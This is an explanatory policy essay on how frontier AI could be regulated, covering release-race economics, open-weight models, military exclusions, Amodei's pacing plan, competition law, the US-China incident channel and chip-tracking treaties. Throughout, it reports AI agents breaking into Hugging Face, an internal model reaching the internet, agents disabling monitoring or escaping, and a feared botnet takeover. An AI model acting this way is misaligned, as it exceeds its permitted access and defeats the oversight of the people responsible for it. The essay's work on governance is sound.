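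*How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an article by a legal scholar in Homeland Security Newswire, instead proposes legal duties based on the interests that AI can harm, namely privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. These duties would cover far more than frontier models. But they could miss the early stages of a loss of control, because an agent that disables its monitoring inside the developer's own systems may not have harmed anyone yet.

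Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, also at Harvard, focus on who can be held responsible. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains their comparison with medieval English law, which held owners responsible for dangerous dogs but had people hunt down wolves, which no one owned or controlled. OpenAI's agents were dangerous, but a court could punish their owner or order it to change its methods. If an agent escaped permanently, there might be no such owner, so on this view the developer should have the strictest duties while it can still control the system.

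People with very different views of the danger might agree on rules for security during training. Lorica considers an AI catastrophe unlikely and is generally wary of new regulation, but he supports concrete security requirements, as well as duties to monitor agents and report serious incidents involving internal models. OpenAI already cuts off live internet access during training, isolates its systems in several layers and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses. A law could require other developers to do the same.

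This would have addressed the July break-in more directly than any rule about release. It would still need inspectors, because in September another of OpenAI's internal models reached the internet through a misconfigured network. A written rule would not have fixed that mistake, but a required test of the network before training might have found it.

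## What can no single jurisdiction's law control?

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, and the EU can take a dangerous model off the European market. Neither can slow down a rival that sells only elsewhere, delete copies of a model that people have already downloaded, or inspect an army's AI systems. Both would also struggle to punish a company with no staff or assets inside their borders.

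### Why a rival outside the law matters

Suppose two equally good developers, A and B, can earn $10 billion between them from their next models. Each can spend three more months on safety tests or release immediately. If they make the same choice, they split the money equally. If only one releases early, it earns $7 billion and the other earns $3 billion. Each model released without the extra tests also costs both companies an expected $1.5 billion, because a serious loss of control would hurt the whole industry.

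| Profit in $ billion (A / B) | B tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5 / 5 | 1.5 / 5.5 |
| **A releases early** | 5.5 / 1.5 | 2 / 2 |

A earns $0.5 billion more by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So each skips the tests and earns $2 billion, although each would earn $5 billion if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the idea to today's AI companies.

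A law that binds only A doesn't change B's choice. A has to run the tests, but its profit falls to $1.5 billion, so it may cut safety work that the law doesn't require, such as monitoring its internal agents. It also has a reason to lobby for weaker rules or move abroad. The law still helps, because one untested model is less dangerous than two.

A law that binds both developers solves the problem if the expected penalty for skipping the tests is more than $0.5 billion. Both then test and earn $5 billion, which helps explain why some developers ask for regulation. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 500 times too small to achieve this. The law also fails if officials can't tell a real test from a token one, or if a third developer outside the law is nearly as good.

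Competition can also push developers towards safer practices. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy a rival's safety practices because job candidates and customers prefer those practices. The developer in the example would test even without a law if an early release cost it more than $0.5 billion in lost staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also makes others race towards superintelligence by joining that race.

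Anthropic's conduct in November is evidence for both views. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. No law required this, and its rivals didn't have to follow. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and showed no sign of slowing down.

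### Open-weight models

If a closed model starts to misbehave, its developer can shut down every copy it runs. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't shut down the copies other people run, and anyone with enough hardware can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The EU can demand tests before publication, since the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk, but no regulator can recall a model after its weights are published.

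A rule for closed developers can hold a capability back only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was comparing countries, but his figure is a reasonable guide because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. He isn't a neutral judge, since he runs a closed developer that favours restrictions on China.

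Suppose a law stops closed developers from releasing a model with a dangerous skill in January 2027. An open-weight model could have that skill between July 2027 and January 2028 on Amodei's estimate, or by April 2027 on Epoch AI's older figure. The delay helps if people use it well, for example by fixing the software flaws such a model could exploit. It helps less against loss of control, because nobody has a comparable fix for a model that evades its overseers.

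Developers can also shorten the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A ban would hinder outside researchers, who can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission. The known break-ins of 2026 mostly involved closed models, so open weights are a bigger problem for the next few years than they have been so far.

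### Military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. Because the exclusion covers only these systems, a developer that sells the same model to banks and armies still has its Article 55 duties for that model. But an army's version might refuse fewer requests and have access to weapons or secret networks, so tests of the civilian version would reveal little about the army's.

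The US state laws barely address national defence, apart from SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes it.

These exclusions matter because military needs can conflict with human control. An army may want a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, but its own operators can't call it back while the link is jammed. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to learn about failures.

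In November, the US and China made a first attempt to fill this gap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency reported a broader remark by Xi, that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

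To work, the agreement would need a definition of "major" and some way to check that an officer really made the decision rather than just approving a machine's plan in three seconds. It also wouldn't cover an agent that escapes during a military test, because nobody would have launched an operation.

### Developers abroad and the pull of large markets

The EU's rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer that serves only Chinese customers has no duties under them, even though its agents could break into European systems. Countries without binding rules have even less influence. Anthropic decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, Mondaq reports, and faced no penalty because such testing is voluntary.

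Supporters of EU regulation reply that a large market's rules spread beyond its borders. Developers seldom build a separate frontier model for Europe because training one is so expensive, so an improvement made for Europeans should reach everyone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect".

There is some evidence that the EU's AI rules have influence outside the EU. OpenAI wrote a single framework to explain its compliance with Californian and EU rules, and CSIS sees an emerging global baseline in the measures that US state laws share with the EU Code. However, the Code and the state laws both drew on what leading developers already did, so their similarity doesn't prove EU influence.

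A developer can also avoid applying a European rule elsewhere by selling a different product in Europe, or none. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU because of competition rules, and Meta withheld a model that could process images, citing uncertainty about regulation. Neither decision was mainly about the AI Act, but both companies were willing to withhold products from a market of about 450 million people for a time. Governments can divide the market too. CSIS reports that in June a US export-control directive blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

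The effect therefore depends on the duty.

| What EU rules require | Would people elsewhere benefit? |
|---|---|
| Protecting the model's weights | Yes, because a thief could use them anywhere |
| Retraining a model that fails a test | Yes, if the developer sells the same model everywhere |
| Tests before the EU release | Only if the developer waits for the results before releasing the model elsewhere |
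| Filters and monitoring of customers | Not necessarily, because a developer can vary these by country |
| Reports to the AI Office | Only indirectly, because foreign officials don't receive them |

The third row shows a serious weakness. A developer could launch a model in the US in March, finish its European paperwork by June and comply fully with EU law, even though the model had already been running for three months. If the developer launched everywhere at once, the EU's rules would protect Americans as well.

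### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that no company or country can slow frontier AI progress alone. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

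The letter would need a government willing to act on it and an agreed way to measure the pace of AI development. Officials could look at training compute, test scores or the share of a company's research that AI does by itself, but a company could be slow on one measure and fast on another.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September because AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers), which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used that time to improve alignment.

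His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get the same sort of access as employees, so they can check whether a company does what it claims. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

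The evaluators would need to be independent of the companies they inspect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm earning $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy.

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a US law that would require frontier companies to assess risks when they start training a model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Regulators could block any of these steps. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor, except in safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version of this wait on itself.

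The 90-day wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it influences the next one. If it delayed US developers by the full 90 days, they would lose half of a six-month lead over China. The real loss should be smaller because they could keep working with older models, but the delays would accumulate if every new generation required a wait. Amodei proposes combining the law with strict controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

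Some critics think the plan does too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in response to an earlier Amodei essay that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment.

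Others object to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI start-up, complains that Amodei doesn't explain how to keep the regulators in check. Karpf's objection is strongest against voluntary limits. It is weaker against Amodei's proposed law, because a public agency would set the thresholds, though the companies would surely try to influence the agency.

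### May competitors agree to slow down?

Companies that coordinate before such a law exists may break competition law. If two developers agree to release nothing before March, customers wait longer and have less choice, as they would under a cartel. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

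The request for a waiver has met resistance. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, Mondaq reports. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that safety talks can go ahead without a waiver.

Their view is plausible for much of what developers need to discuss. Huijts distinguishes safety cooperation from agreements to limit output or protect incumbents, and thinks EU competition law could allow companies to discuss common safety standards if the standards don't make it harder for newcomers to enter or expand. Sharing a better way to isolate a test environment would probably be allowed. Agreeing on a joint release date would be much riskier legally, but that is the agreement that would solve the dilemma between A and B.

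One way round the problem is to tie a pause to a dangerous test result instead of a date. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed this in 2023:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause similar work.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
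5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet agreed thresholds.

The scheme could be voluntary, contractual or compulsory, and a shared auditor could run the tests so that rivals don't have to exchange secrets. It would need tests that models can't recognise, and every leading developer would have to take part. If a statute required the scheme, companies wouldn't need to agree with each other to set it up, so they would have much less to fear from competition law.

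### The US–China dialogue

In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US kept chip export controls out of the talks. Within a week, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

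The announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would trigger an alert, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Bessent said in November that the two sides would also exchange methods for testing models before release. Neither side promised to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

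Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

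In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. The US doesn't yet meet the first condition. It has no federal reporting law for frontier developers, and California decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had hacked a Chinese company instead, the US government might have had nothing to pass on unless OpenAI volunteered the information.

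The experts also expect different thresholds for an alert. Triolo expects one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's threshold is better for preventing a loss of control because it would produce warnings while the damage is still small. But it would require each government to admit embarrassing failures to its main rival.

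### A treaty with verification

The dialogue lets governments talk, but a treaty could oblige them to limit what developers build. More than 50,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 public appeal to prohibit superintelligence when the AI Safety Newsletter described it. Later that year, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published a draft agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and verify the limit by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them.

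Chips are a sensible thing to track because large training runs need so many. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds). Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would then take:

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

About 29,000 chips would use about 40 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. A country would find it hard to hide a site of that size from inspectors who have satellite images and sales records. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would be harder to enforce, because a training run of that size needs only about 2,900 chips. Dangerous models will also need fewer chips as training methods improve, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. A limit on training also would not cover existing models, which need far less hardware to run than to train.

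Inspectors would also have to catch a country that secretly broke the limit before it could build a dangerous model. If building one took six months, catching the violation after three would leave time to respond. Inspectors would also need access to military data centres, or each side would suspect the other of training models there.

A treaty is politically difficult because it needs China to admit foreign inspectors while the US is restricting its supply of chips. China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already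 be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

A narrower agreement to report escaped agents would be easier to check, because the victim often notices the attack, as Hugging Face did in July. If a government did not report an attack by its agents, the country whose systems they broke into might expose it.
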